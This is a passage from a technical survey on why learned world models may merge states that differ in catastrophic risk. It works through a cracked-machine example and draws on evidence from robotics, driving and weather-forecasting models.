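| Sound | 0 | 0.393 | 0.001 |
| Cracked | 0.632 | 0.393 | 0.001 |

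When sound and cracked machines are equally common, the model greatly overestimates the risk for a sound machine and underestimates it for a cracked one. When cracked machines are rare, the forecast is nearly right for a sound machine but about 630 times too low for a cracked one.

The merged model is also miscalibrated over long runs. In a fleet that starts with equal numbers of both kinds of machine, 31.6% fail within 10,000 cycles, but the model forecasts 39.3%. The forecast is too high because cracked machines drop out as they fail. By the end, only about 27% of the surviving machines are cracked, so the fleet's failure rate per cycle has fallen by almost half. Unless the latent state records how long a machine has run, the model keeps forecasting the original rate. A model can therefore pass a calibration check on single cycles when its long-run forecasts are wrong even on average.

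### Why a small gap in log loss guarantees little

One might hope that a very small rise in log loss limits the damage. The usual tool for such an argument is Pinsker's inequality, which concerns the total variation distance between two distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

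The divergence on the right is the excess log loss of a model that predicts $Q$ when the truth is $P$. At $w = 1/2$ it averages 0.000035 nats per visit, so the inequality guarantees an average error of at most 0.0042 per cycle. The actual average error is 0.00005, about 80 times smaller. The per-cycle bounds add up to more than 1 after about 240 cycles, beyond which they no longer limit a probability.

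The square root does much of the harm here, since it turns a tiny loss into a much larger possible error. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a refined version of Pinsker's inequality that is tighter for small probabilities. If one already knows that no failure probability exceeds 0.0001, the refined bound on the average error is

$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.0001 \times 0.000035} \approx 0.000083$$

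per cycle. Over 10,000 cycles this still adds up to 0.83.

Applying Pinsker's inequality once, to the whole run, works better. Log losses add up from cycle to cycle for as long as a machine runs, and over 10,000 cycles the total excess is 0.31 nats on average. The inequality then limits the average error in the probability of failure to 0.39, and the actual average error is 0.32. The bound is now fairly accurate, and it is large because the model's error is large. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 over 10,000 cycles, the excess would have to stay below 0.00000002 nats per cycle, less than a thousandth of the excess that merging causes.

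When cracked machines are rare, a large error on them barely changes the average. At $w = 0.001$, the excess over the whole run averages only 0.005 nats per machine, and Pinsker's inequality limits the average error to about 0.05. The forecast for the cracked machine is still off by 0.63, but the other 999 machines in 1,000 are sound. For the cracked machine alone, the excess is 3.7 nats, and Pinsker's bound exceeds 1, which is too large to be informative. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends for large divergences, gives a bound of 0.99.

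The guarantees of Delgrange and colleagues have the same weakness. They bound the average gap between a learned latent model and the real environment by a multiple of the model's average transition error. For two particular states that share a latent state, the bound also has to include one over the frequency of each. In the machine example these factors exactly cancel the benefit of rarity. Whatever the value of $w$, the bound comes to

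$$\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes an event $t$ steps away count $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, which stretches the horizon to roughly 10,000 cycles, the bound is about 2. Delgrange and colleagues also note that training on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as they do, need not deliver the theoretical guarantees, although it worked well in their experiments.

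The simulation lemma is a general result of this kind in reinforcement learning. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version for rewards between 0 and 1, in which the error in a policy's value is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average total variation per step. For the merged machines with $w = 1/2$, this bound is 9,999, which is uninformative because no policy can be worth more than 10,000. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel (2024) attributes such uninformative bounds to a loose treatment of compounding errors and derives a bound that is tight, including its constants.

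Tighter analysis cannot remove a real error, though. For example, if a running machine earns 1 per cycle, a sound one is worth 10,000 and a cracked one about 5,000, but the merged model values both at about 6,667. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also concludes from the tightness results that improvement has to come from the learning objective.

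*Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) gives a more favourable result. When an agent fits a model by maximum likelihood and plans inside it, the amount of data it needs hardly grows with the horizon, provided the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and 1. If a catastrophe reduces reward by 1 and a precaution reduces it by one millionth, an error of 0.001 is small relative to that range but equals the combined loss from 1,000 precautions. More data also doesn't help if the latent state has already dropped the mark.

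### Whether to stop the machine

Suppose that stopping a machine for one cycle costs 1 and a failure costs 1,000,000. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the probability of failure in that cycle exceeds one in a million. An operator who can tell cracked machines from sound ones stops the cracked ones and runs the others.

With $w = 1/2$, the merged model forecasts 0.00005 for every machine, which is 50 times the threshold. An operator who relies on it stops them all. No machine fails, but the sound ones did not need to be stopped.

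With $w = 0.001$, the forecast is one in ten million, so the operator never stops a machine. Each cracked machine then has an expected loss of 100 per cycle, which the operator could avoid for 1. Over 10,000 cycles, the expected loss from a cracked machine is 632,000, while stopping it every cycle would cost 10,000.

The mistake happened before planning, when the encoder discarded the mark, so a better planner would not change this decision. A planner that can't distinguish the machines is right to run them all, because running them all loses 0.1 per visit on average and stopping them all loses 1.

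The next table compares the merged model with one that separates the machines. The extra cost is an average over all visits.

| Share of cracked machines $w$ | Decision under the merged model | Extra cost per visit | Rise in log loss per visit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always stop | 0.50 | 0.000035 |
| 0.02 | Always stop | 0.98 | 0.0000078 |
| 0.005 | Never stop | 0.50 | 0.0000026 |
| 0.001 | Never stop | 0.10 | 0.0000007 |

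The merged forecast crosses the threshold at $w = 0.01$. The decision changes there, and the extra cost peaks at almost 1 per visit. The log loss keeps falling as cracked machines become rarer, with no peak at that point.

On average, needless caution at $w = 1/2$ costs five times as much as never stopping at $w = 0.001$. But the cautious operator's extra cost comes in small, predictable amounts, whereas the other operator's falls entirely on one machine in a thousand, as a catastrophe. If the figure of 1,000,000 covers all the harm, never stopping at $w = 0.001$ is the better situation by expected cost. Someone who cares about the worst outcomes in their own right would judge differently, and risk measures such as CVaR exist for this purpose (see "Training the model to preserve risk as well as average return").

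These figures also apply only if the mix of machines in use matches the mix in the training log. A model that separates the machines forecasts 0.0001 for a cracked machine whatever the mix, but a merged forecast depends on the training mix. If a model that merges the machines were trained on a log with one cracked visit in a thousand and then used at a site where half the machines are cracked, its operator would still never stop, at an extra cost of about 50 per visit.

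*A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025) proposes that an abstraction should discard only distinctions that are negligible for its intended use. For decisions like this one, merging states is harmless if their shared forecast and true risks all lie on the same side of every threshold that someone will act on. Merging is wasteful if the forecast is above a threshold but the safer state's true risk is below it, and dangerous if the forecast is below a threshold but the riskier state's true risk is above it.

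Changing the decision's horizon can move a merge from one of these categories to another. Suppose that replacing a machine with a sound one costs 1% of what a failure would cost, so replacement pays when the risk exceeds 0.01. Over a single cycle, both true risks and any merged forecast are far below that threshold, so the merge is harmless. Now suppose the machine will run for 10,000 cycles at a remote site without another inspection. With $w = 1/2$, the merged forecast is 0.393, so the operator replaces every machine, including the sound ones. With $w = 0.001$, the forecast is 0.001, so the operator sends out cracked machines that have a 63% chance of failing.

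## When a trained model merges the states and when it does not

Merging the sound and cracked machines raises the log loss only slightly. A model with unlimited data, enough capacity and a perfect optimiser would still keep states that differ in risk separate, because only the true probabilities minimise the expected log loss.

Even a crude model can come close to the ideal. After a million cycles of cracked machines, a table of counts with one row for marked machines and one for unmarked machines would contain about 100 failures, and its estimate of their risk would typically be off by about 10%. In Kim's general version, the ideal that recurrent world models approximate is a latent state equal to the exact belief state, which is the probability distribution over the true states given the history. If the environment's dynamics and rewards are also known, this latent state is sufficient both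 for predicting observations and for choosing the best actions. Whether a real model merges the machines depends on how its training departs from these conditions.

### A penalty on information in the latent state

The variational objective charges the encoder for information that the transition model did not predict. Let $b$ be the weight of this charge relative to the prediction loss. With $w = 1/2$, telling the machines apart takes $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so recording the mark costs $b \ln 2$. It lowers the log loss on the outcome by $(e/2)\ln 2$. If the encoder has to record the mark afresh in every cycle, keeping the distinction pays only when

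$$b < \frac{e}{2} = 0.00005.$$

A model with memory incurs the penalty only once, when it first sees the mark. Its recurrent state then carries the information forward, so the transition model can predict the mark. The savings add up over $T$ cycles, and the condition becomes roughly $b < Te/2$. For $T = 64$, the threshold is 0.0032. More data changes neither threshold, because extra visits increase the penalty and the savings in the same proportion. The share of cracked machines has little effect, because a rarer mark also takes less information to record on average. At $w = 0.001$, the threshold for recording the mark afresh is 0.000087.

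Current systems use far larger weights. Du and Chen (2026), in *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*, train a recurrent model of video on the plain variational objective, where $b = 1$. By default, their transition model also replaces its whole latent state with a random draw once in 1,000 steps. They accept the added loss, at most 0.001 nats per step, to keep long simulations stable. That bound is about 29 times what merging the machines would add.

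DreamerV3 gives a weight of 0.1 to the copy of the penalty that trains the encoder, which is 2,000 times the threshold for recording the mark afresh and 31 times the one for 64 cycles of memory. The model would have to remember the mark for about 2,000 cycles before better failure forecasts alone outweighed the penalty.

Reconstruction changes the answer, because recording the mark also improves the reconstructed image. With a unit-variance decoder, recording it lowers the reconstruction loss by about 0.005 nats per cycle. At $b = 0.1$, this offsets the penalty for recording the mark after about 14 cycles in memory, or about 54 cycles at half the contrast.

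DreamerV3's free bits, an allowance of one nat per step, cover the whole latent state. If nothing else in the scene is unpredictable, the 0.69 nats for the mark fit within the allowance, and the encoder can record the mark without adding to the loss. If people moving in the background already use up the nat, recording the mark again adds the full 0.1 per nat. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) divides the random part of its latent state into two groups and gives each its own one-nat allowance, so unpredictability in one group can't use up the other's allowance. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) keeps DreamerV3's allowance but replaces image reconstruction with the prediction of an internal representation, so recording a mark is not guaranteed to lower the loss just because the mark is part of the image.

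Free bits help less when cracked machines are rare, because the allowance applies to each step, not to the average. At $w = 0.001$, the divergence when a cracked machine first appears is about 6.9 nats. Free bits exempt one nat, and the other 5.9 add 0.59 to the loss at weight 0.1. Recording the mark lowers the image loss for a cracked machine by 0.02 nats per cycle, so offsetting the 0.59 takes about 30 cycles.

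The allowance also affects the failure forecast itself. Hafner and colleagues apply the same clipping to the copy of the divergence that trains the transition model. If the scene is otherwise predictable and the transition model gives failure a probability $p$, the divergence is about $-\ln(1-p)$ when the machine keeps running and $\ln(1/p)$ when it fails. For any $p$ between 0.37 and 0.63, both are at most one nat, so the clipped loss is at its minimum. Below 0.37, only failures produce a gradient, which raises $p$.

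The clipped loss is therefore not a proper scoring rule. In a quiet scene, it favours failure forecasts that are thousands of times too high. It also does not train the model to distinguish the machines, because using one inflated forecast for both minimises the loss. DreamerV3's continuation flag has an unclipped log loss, but the head that predicts the flag takes the current latent state as input. That state already contains any failure, so this loss does not correct the forecast. In a busy scene, where the divergence stays above one nat, the clipping has no effect and the ordinary log loss applies.

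Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) does not use the penalty. It trains its tokenizer on squared error plus 0.2 times a perceptual distance between images, and limits information by passing each frame through a narrow layer. It then freezes the tokenizer while the dynamics model learns. *CausalDreamer* builds on the same recipe. Such a tokenizer finishes training before anything predicts a failure, so improving the failure forecast cannot change which details it keeps. It will preserve the mark only if the mark helps it reconstruct the frame.

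### A latent state with too few dimensions

Even without a penalty, a latent state can be too small to hold everything in the data. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this problem in a very small network. Its input $x$ lists $n$ features, which are properties such as "mark present", each with a strength that is zero when the feature is absent. The network compresses them into $m < n$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and reconstructs the input as

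$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + \beta),$$

where $\beta$ is a list of learned offsets and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Without the ReLU, the best such network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. With it, the network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They trained a network with two dimensions on five features. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five.

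Storing a feature improves its own reconstruction but interferes with the features that share its dimensions. Rarity lowers both the benefit and the interference. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) compares the two for a network that is already full and adds one more feature opposite an existing one. If each feature is active independently with probability $p$, the gain is roughly proportional to $p$, but the interference is proportional to $p^2$ because it arises only when both features are active. With the strengths used in the paper, the gain is $\frac{4}{3}p - p^2$ and the interference is $\frac{4}{3}p^2$. The gain is therefore about 100 times larger than the interference at $p = 0.01$ and about 10,000 times larger at $p = 0.0001$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that rare features are easier to pack into superposition. So a network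 need not drop a feature just because it is rare.

The cracked machine, however, is rare in two ways. The mark appears on a share $w$ of visits, and failure follows it with probability $e$. Only the rarity of the mark lowers the interference. To see this, suppose that the mark shares one dimension with an ordinary feature that is active a share $p$ of the time. Elhage and colleagues give each feature an importance, which is its weight in the loss. Let the ordinary feature have importance 1 and the mark importance $I$. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a small $w$, dropping the mark costs about $wI/3$ and sharing the dimension costs about $wp(1+I)/6$. Sharing is better when, roughly,

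$$I > \frac{p}{2}.$$

The frequency $w$ cancels out, so under these assumptions the rarity of cracked machines does not affect whether a mark is worth storing, but the mark's importance does. If the mark only helps forecast failure, its importance is of the order of $e$, or 0.0001, and it should share a dimension only with features active less than about 0.02% of the time. A mark that also improves the image is far more important to the loss, so the network can store it alongside much more common features.

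This calculation has only two features. With many, a narrow network does drop the rare ones first. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 features, with about 50 active at a time. Below a critical width, a network stored some features and dropped others even when all were equally frequent. The critical width is proportional to $E \ln(n/E)$, where $n$ is the number of features and $E$ is the average number active at a time. Here that expression is about 265, but the constant factor is unknown. When frequencies differed, the rarest features were the last to be stored. A likely reason is that other features leak into the mark's output on frames without a mark, and this error doesn't shrink in proportion to $w$, as the benefit of storing the mark does.

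How far this carries over to world models is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Guo and colleagues tested only moderately unequal frequencies. In a robot's log, some features may appear in every second frame and others in one frame in a million. However, Guo and colleagues cite a study in which narrow networks trained to imitate a language model stopped improving at a level the researchers attributed to dropped features.

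### Weak gradients

A model may have the capacity to keep the mark, and face no penalty for keeping it, yet still take very long to learn what the mark means. *A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (Wang, 2026) analyses this problem for a model that forecasts which patients will see a specialist or start a prescription during an advertising campaign. The model keeps a latent state for each patient. One head predicts the probability $h$ of the event in the coming week, and another predicts the patient's exposure to advertisements.

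Wang compares the two heads by their Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, which measures how firmly the data determine a parameter. If $\eta$ is the log-odds of the event, one patient-week contributes

$$h(1-h)\left(\frac{\partial \eta}{\partial u}\right)^2$$

to the information about an encoder parameter $u$. Specialist visits occur at a rate of about 0.009 per patient-week. The factor $h(1-h)$ therefore limits the outcome term to at most about 1% of the squared-gradient scale available to the encoder. Prescriptions are ten times rarer, which lowers the limit to about 0.1%, and for a cracked machine it would be 0.01%. The exposure loss has no such factor and supplies a signal every week.

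Wang tested the argument by removing the exposure loss. The table shows the errors in the forecast number of remaining prescriptions.

| Week of forecast | With exposure loss | Without exposure loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| 13 | 2.6% | 8.2% |
| 26 | 0.8% | 11.1% |
| 39 | 23.4% | 5.6% |

Only 76 prescriptions remained at week 39, too few to rank the two versions. Forecasts of the more common specialist visits did not consistently get worse without the exposure loss. Wang calls the result supportive rather than conclusive. It is weaker still as evidence about merging, because the exposure loss improved the forecast total without clearly improving how well the model separated high-risk from low-risk patients.

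A frequent training signal can help the model represent the mark only if it rewards features that include it. Some training setups also block the direct signal. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), a separate predictor learns the task rewards during pretraining, but its gradients cannot change the world model. A catastrophe that showed up only as a low reward would then not affect the latent state.

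How long learning takes depends on the optimiser. If the only parameter is the log-odds of failure for a cracked machine, plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 corrects it in roughly $1/(we)$ steps, which is 20,000 steps at $w = 1/2$ and 10 million at $w = 0.001$. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) explains that a larger step size doesn't solve this, because the step that suits a rare class would make training on the common classes unstable.

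For a simplified classification problem, Kunstner and colleagues prove that under gradient descent, the loss on a class with frequency $\pi$ falls as $1/(\pi t)$, where $t$ is training time. Under sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient component, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on $\pi$. Sign descent is a simplified form of Adam, a common optimiser that scales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients.

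They also added roughly 10,000 classes of five images each to a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, so that rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both. Each step used the full dataset, so small batches that missed the rare classes were not the cause. Giving rare classes more weight also helped gradient descent in their tests (see "Reweighting the loss toward rare outcomes").

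Muon, a newer optimiser, makes each update to a weight matrix about the same size in every independent direction. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 160 million parameters on facts about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Every optimiser learned the frequent people almost perfectly. Muon did best on the rare ones, followed by Adam and then gradient descent. The paper also proves that, in a one-layer model, Muon learns common and rare facts almost equally well, whereas how evenly Adam learns them depends on how the network represents the facts.

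*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) likewise found that small models trained on simple stories learned both rare and frequent words faster with Muon than with Adam. According to *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026), making artificial training data more imbalanced raised a normalised measure of the loss's sharpness from 1.63 to 2.38 for Adam, but only from 1.00 to 1.25 for Muon.

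The rare inputs in these experiments have a definite right answer. A cracked machine is also a rare input, but it fails on only 1 cycle in 10,000. On the other 9,999, the gradient lowers the failure forecast. Sign descent on one cycle at a time would take 9,999 equal steps down for every step up, driving the forecast towards zero. Near the true risk, it would need around 7,000 cracked cycles in each batch to step in the right direction about half the time. Adam averages over recent batches, which reduces this problem but may not remove it when failures are thousands of batches apart. An optimiser that learns rare words quickly may therefore still learn rare failures badly.

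### Logs with few failures or none

Limited data is the simplest obstacle. The chance that a log of $n$ independent cycles of cracked machines contains no failure is

$$(1-e)^n \approx \exp(-en).$$

The chance that a log contains no failure is 90% for 1,000 cycles, 37% for 10,000 and about 0.005% for 100,000. Only cycles with cracked machines count, so a log of a million visits can still be too short. At $w = 0.001$, it contains only about 1,000 such cycles and has a 90% chance of containing no failure.

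Even when the log contains a failure, the model can memorise it instead of learning that the mark predicts failure. Suppose a log has 10,000 visits, half of them to cracked machines, and one failure. Using the mark to forecast failure lowers the total training loss by 0.69 nats. Memorising the visit with the failure, for example from a reflection in the frame, lowers it by 10.2 nats, about 15 times as much. A large network that trains on the same log many times can memorise that visit and forecast almost no risk for every other cracked machine. Training on each visit only once largely avoids this, because memorising a visit doesn't lower the loss on the visits that follow.

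In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that a lack of data is the main cause of false predictions in world models. They trained a Dreamer 4-type model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in situations with little training data. In one example, the tokenizer redraws an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from the training data. The tokenizer has in effect merged the two mazes before the dynamics model predicts anything.

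They measure coverage by how often a situation appears in the data, not by how often a rare outcome follows it. A log can therefore cover the cracked machine well and still contain no failure. Collecting more data fixes the shortage of failures, but it would not help a model whose information penalty is above the threshold.

### Conditions and predicted results

The predictions below are for machines with a visible mark. Several conditions can hold at once.

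| Condition | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Unlimited data, enough capacity, no penalty, complete optimisation | Separate states and exact forecasts |
| Penalty weight above about $Te/2$, free bits used up | Merged, unless the mark improves the image enough |
| Divergence below one nat, $w = 1/2$ | Mark costs nothing to keep, but the failure forecast can be far too high |
| Tokenizer frozen before the dynamics model trains | Mark kept only if it helps redraw the frame |
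| Too few latent dimensions | Conspicuous marks share dimensions; a mark useful only for forecasting failure is usually lost |
| Weak gradients from rare failures | Forecasts for the two machines stay close for a long time; Adam and Muon help with rare inputs, less clearly with rare outcomes |
| Far fewer than $1/e$ cycles of cracked machines | Forecast near zero for both machines, even if the latent state records the mark |

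## What trained models show in robotics, driving and weather forecasting

Few experiments on trained models were designed to separate merging from missing data and partial observability, but their setup often shows which one caused a failure. The most detailed results come from robot arms and weather forecasts, where the extreme outcomes were much more common than the cracked machine's failures.

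### Hazards that a camera cannot show

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2026), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, gave a robot arm two cooking tasks in which a colour camera cannot fully show the danger. In the first, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from heating above 72°C. They trained Dreamer world models on 180 recorded trajectories of a person moving the pan up and down by remote control. One model received only colour images, while another also received thermal images. For each model they trained a safety filter, a controller that overrides the robot's planned action when the model predicts that the wax will exceed the limit. The planned action was to leave the pan on the hotplate.

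The filter with the thermal camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. In 85% of trials, the camera-only filter failed to lift it and prevent overheating.

The camera-only model's errors were mostly false alarms. Kim and colleagues used recorded data to compare how well the two models predicted the outcome of the next 16 steps. About 10% of the outcomes were unsafe, and each model wrongly predicted safety in about 2% of all cases. False alarms made up 14.9% of cases for the camera-only model and 0.4% for the other. In one sequence, the camera-only model still predicted overheating even though the arm lifted the pan. Such a model gives a filter little basis for choosing to lift the pan rather than leave it where it is.

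In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate and had to avoid spilling rice. The bottle was empty in half of the 650 training trajectories. A camera shows a spill once it has happened, but not whether the bottle is full. One model received only camera images, and a second also received readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger. Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials with a full bottle and a policy trained to spill it, and recorded each model's predicted probability of a spill for every action chunk, a block of 16 planned steps. The camera-only model predicted a probability below 0.2 for more than half of the chunks that caused a spill. The model with the touch sensor did so for only one of these chunks.

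Both tasks mainly show the effect of partial observability rather than rarity, since about 10% of the wax outcomes and 25% of the rice outcomes in the prediction test were unsafe. But partial observability may not explain the whole error on the rice. If half the bottles are full and a tilt is certain to spill a full one, the right forecast from images alone is about 0.5. A forecast below 0.2 is too low, unless the images also left it unclear whether the tilt would go far enough to spill the rice.

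### Measuring whether the encoder's output contains the danger

Kim and colleagues also propose a diagnostic for this kind of failure. They train a linear classifier to predict the safety label $Y$ from the encoder's output $X$, and measure its log loss on trajectories that the world model has not seen. The best constant forecast has a log loss equal to the label's entropy, $H(Y)$. The reduction below that level gives a lower bound on the mutual information between output and label:

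$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} \ge \frac{H(Y) - \text{log loss of the classifier}}{H(Y)}.$$

A value of 0 means the classifier found nothing useful, and a value of 1 means the encoder's output determines the label. Balanced accuracy, in the last column of the table, is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases.

| Task and sensor | Normalised mutual information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
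|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, thermal camera | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

For the wax, an accuracy of 0.87 looks good only because most cases are safe. The mutual information shows the problem more clearly, but the estimate is rough because it comes from only four evaluation trajectories. For the rice, the colour camera scores 0.962 even though its forecasts of spills were poor, because the label describes the present and a spill is easy to see once it has happened. A test for missing forecasts therefore has to use future labels.

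When the catastrophic branch is rare, even a good encoder scores low at predicting future labels. Suppose the label is whether a machine fails in the coming cycle, and half the visits are to cracked machines. An encoder that records the mark perfectly would score only about 0.06, because whether a cracked machine fails in that cycle is still almost entirely chance. An encoder that drops the mark would score 0. Telling 0.06 from 0 would take a test set with many failures. Testing whether the encoder's output predicts the mark itself is much easier, but an engineer has to know about the mark first.

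### Changing the training target and the alarm threshold

Kim and colleagues then trained a third wax model that still received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and thermal images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The normalised mutual information stayed low, at 0.15, so the extra target had not made the temperature readable from a colour image. This filter lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with the thermal camera.

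The missing sensor thus explains the poor timing, but the original training loss partly explains the choice of action. Adding thermal images to the loss apparently taught the model that lifting the pan reduces the risk. The experiment cannot show whether the improvement came from a better latent state or a better transition model. In either case, the thermal target affects the loss on every frame, whereas a violation label changes only when the wax overheats.

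For the rice, Kim and colleagues changed only the alarm threshold, not the world models. They used 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold that should let through about 12% of spills. The robot would pour only if the predicted spill probability stayed below 0.02 for the camera-only model, or below 0.24 for the model with the touch sensor. With full bottles, both versions poured in 14% of trials. With empty bottles, the camera-only version blocked 82% of the harmless pours, and the version with the touch sensor blocked 40%.

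A lower threshold makes the robot more cautious but does not help it distinguish full bottles from empty ones. It also requires known failures, and collecting 50 from cracked machines would take about 500,000 cycles.

### Visible details that a model may lose

Merging is harder to demonstrate than a missing sensor, because an experimenter has to rule out the other two causes and show that the latent state has lost the distinction. Wang and colleagues' survey of world-model safety discusses two papers that come close to demonstrating it, RePo and Policy-shaped Prediction. Both study agents that learn from images with distracting backgrounds. They found that background changes can harm performance, and that an irrelevant background can take up a model's capacity even when it is predictable.

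These results support the claim that reconstruction favours features that are easy to see. They do not establish that a model lost information about a hazard, because the experiments measured task performance and did not identify which latent features encode physical danger. Wang and colleagues also warn that a feature irrelevant to reward may still matter for safety. For example, if a robot's reward counts only the parts a machine produces, the faint mark barely affects the reward until the machine fails.

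In *Small Features Matter*, Ikram, Christ and colleagues (2025) start from the same problem, that pixel reconstruction may favour irrelevant features over small but important ones. They added a loss to DreamerV3 that trains it to predict its own internal representation over time. The agent then performed better on a set of Atari games and on control tasks with visual distractions. This fits the idea that the original model had neglected small details, but it is only indirect evidence of merging. A detail that affects scores in ordinary play also provides a training signal far more often than a crack that leads to failure once in 10,000 cycles.

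Wang and colleagues find similar limits in research on prediction quality. One study they cover found that a model's one-step likelihood need not correlate with how well an agent performs when it uses the model. Researchers studying calibration have improved uncertainty estimates on average, but have not shown that the estimates are calibrated for rare hazards. Average calibration is also a weak guarantee for planning, because a planner selects the futures that look most favourable, and those are more likely to include the model's over-optimistic errors.

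They propose a more direct test, which compares two models and records whether any safety-relevant decision changes, such as which plan counts as feasible or which action ranks safest. For the machines, the test could detect the dangerous merge before a machine fails, because the two models would recommend different actions for a cracked machine. But it needs a reference model that already distinguishes cracked machines from intact ones.

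### Collisions and cyclones missing from the data

Driving models are a more likely example of missing data. In the test on real crash scenes described in the first section, Vista generated a collision in only 9% of scenes and GEM in only 12%. The test included only scenes that ended in a crash, and some drivers in similar situations swerve in time, so even a perfect forecaster might score below 100%. But half a second before impact, drivers usually have little time to avoid a crash, so this selection can hardly explain such low rates. The shortage of collisions in driving logs is a more plausible cause, though the test did not examine what the models' latent states contained.

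In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of missing data by training versions of the weather model FourCastNet on global data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every snapshot with a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 or above), about a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same number of other snapshots. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different initial states per storm.

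The model trained on all the data and the control model both forecast the storms' intensification fairly well, although they underestimated the final strength. The model trained without any strong cyclones failed. The central pressure in its typical forecasts barely fell below 980 hectopascals, whereas all the test storms fell below 970 (lower pressure means a stronger storm). When Sun and colleagues started it from an already strong storm, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

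The failure did not show up in ordinary scores, because all three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. The model trained without strong cyclones also predicted the storms' tracks about as well as the full model. Strong cyclones appeared in a quarter of the snapshots, but each one covers a small part of the globe, so errors on them have little effect on a global average.

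Training on storms from another region helped when the physics was similar. A model whose training data excluded strong cyclones only in the western Pacific could still partly forecast them there, apparently because the data included strong Atlantic storms. For 3 of 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on the full dataset. Training on storms outside the tropics did not help. They also reach very low pressures, but they form and grow by a different mechanism.

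Sun and colleagues conclude that weighting the loss can help a model learn rare events in the training set, but not events absent from it. They suggest adding strong storms from physics-based simulations (see "Sampling rare events more often").

A newer result suggests that a model can sometimes go beyond its training data. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, which generates hourly rainfall maps for southeast Texas. They removed the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, from its training data. They then gave StormGen the first hours of each removed storm, and it generated 32 continuations. For a typical storm, about 34% of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity.

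However, Tsao and colleagues instructed StormGen to produce a storm from an extreme category, while FourCastNet had to forecast whether the storm would intensify without such an instruction. StormGen's result therefore shows that a model can generate an unseen extreme on request. A planner would also need the probability of that extreme, which the experiment did not test.

### Why a forecast of the average mutes extremes

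Weather models can underestimate extremes even when the training data contain similar events. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. All four are deterministic, meaning that each produces a single forecast. A record was any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counted separately for each land grid cell and each of two times a day.

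Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES over all the data, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records, and their temperature forecasts for heat records were too low. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2018 data and concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

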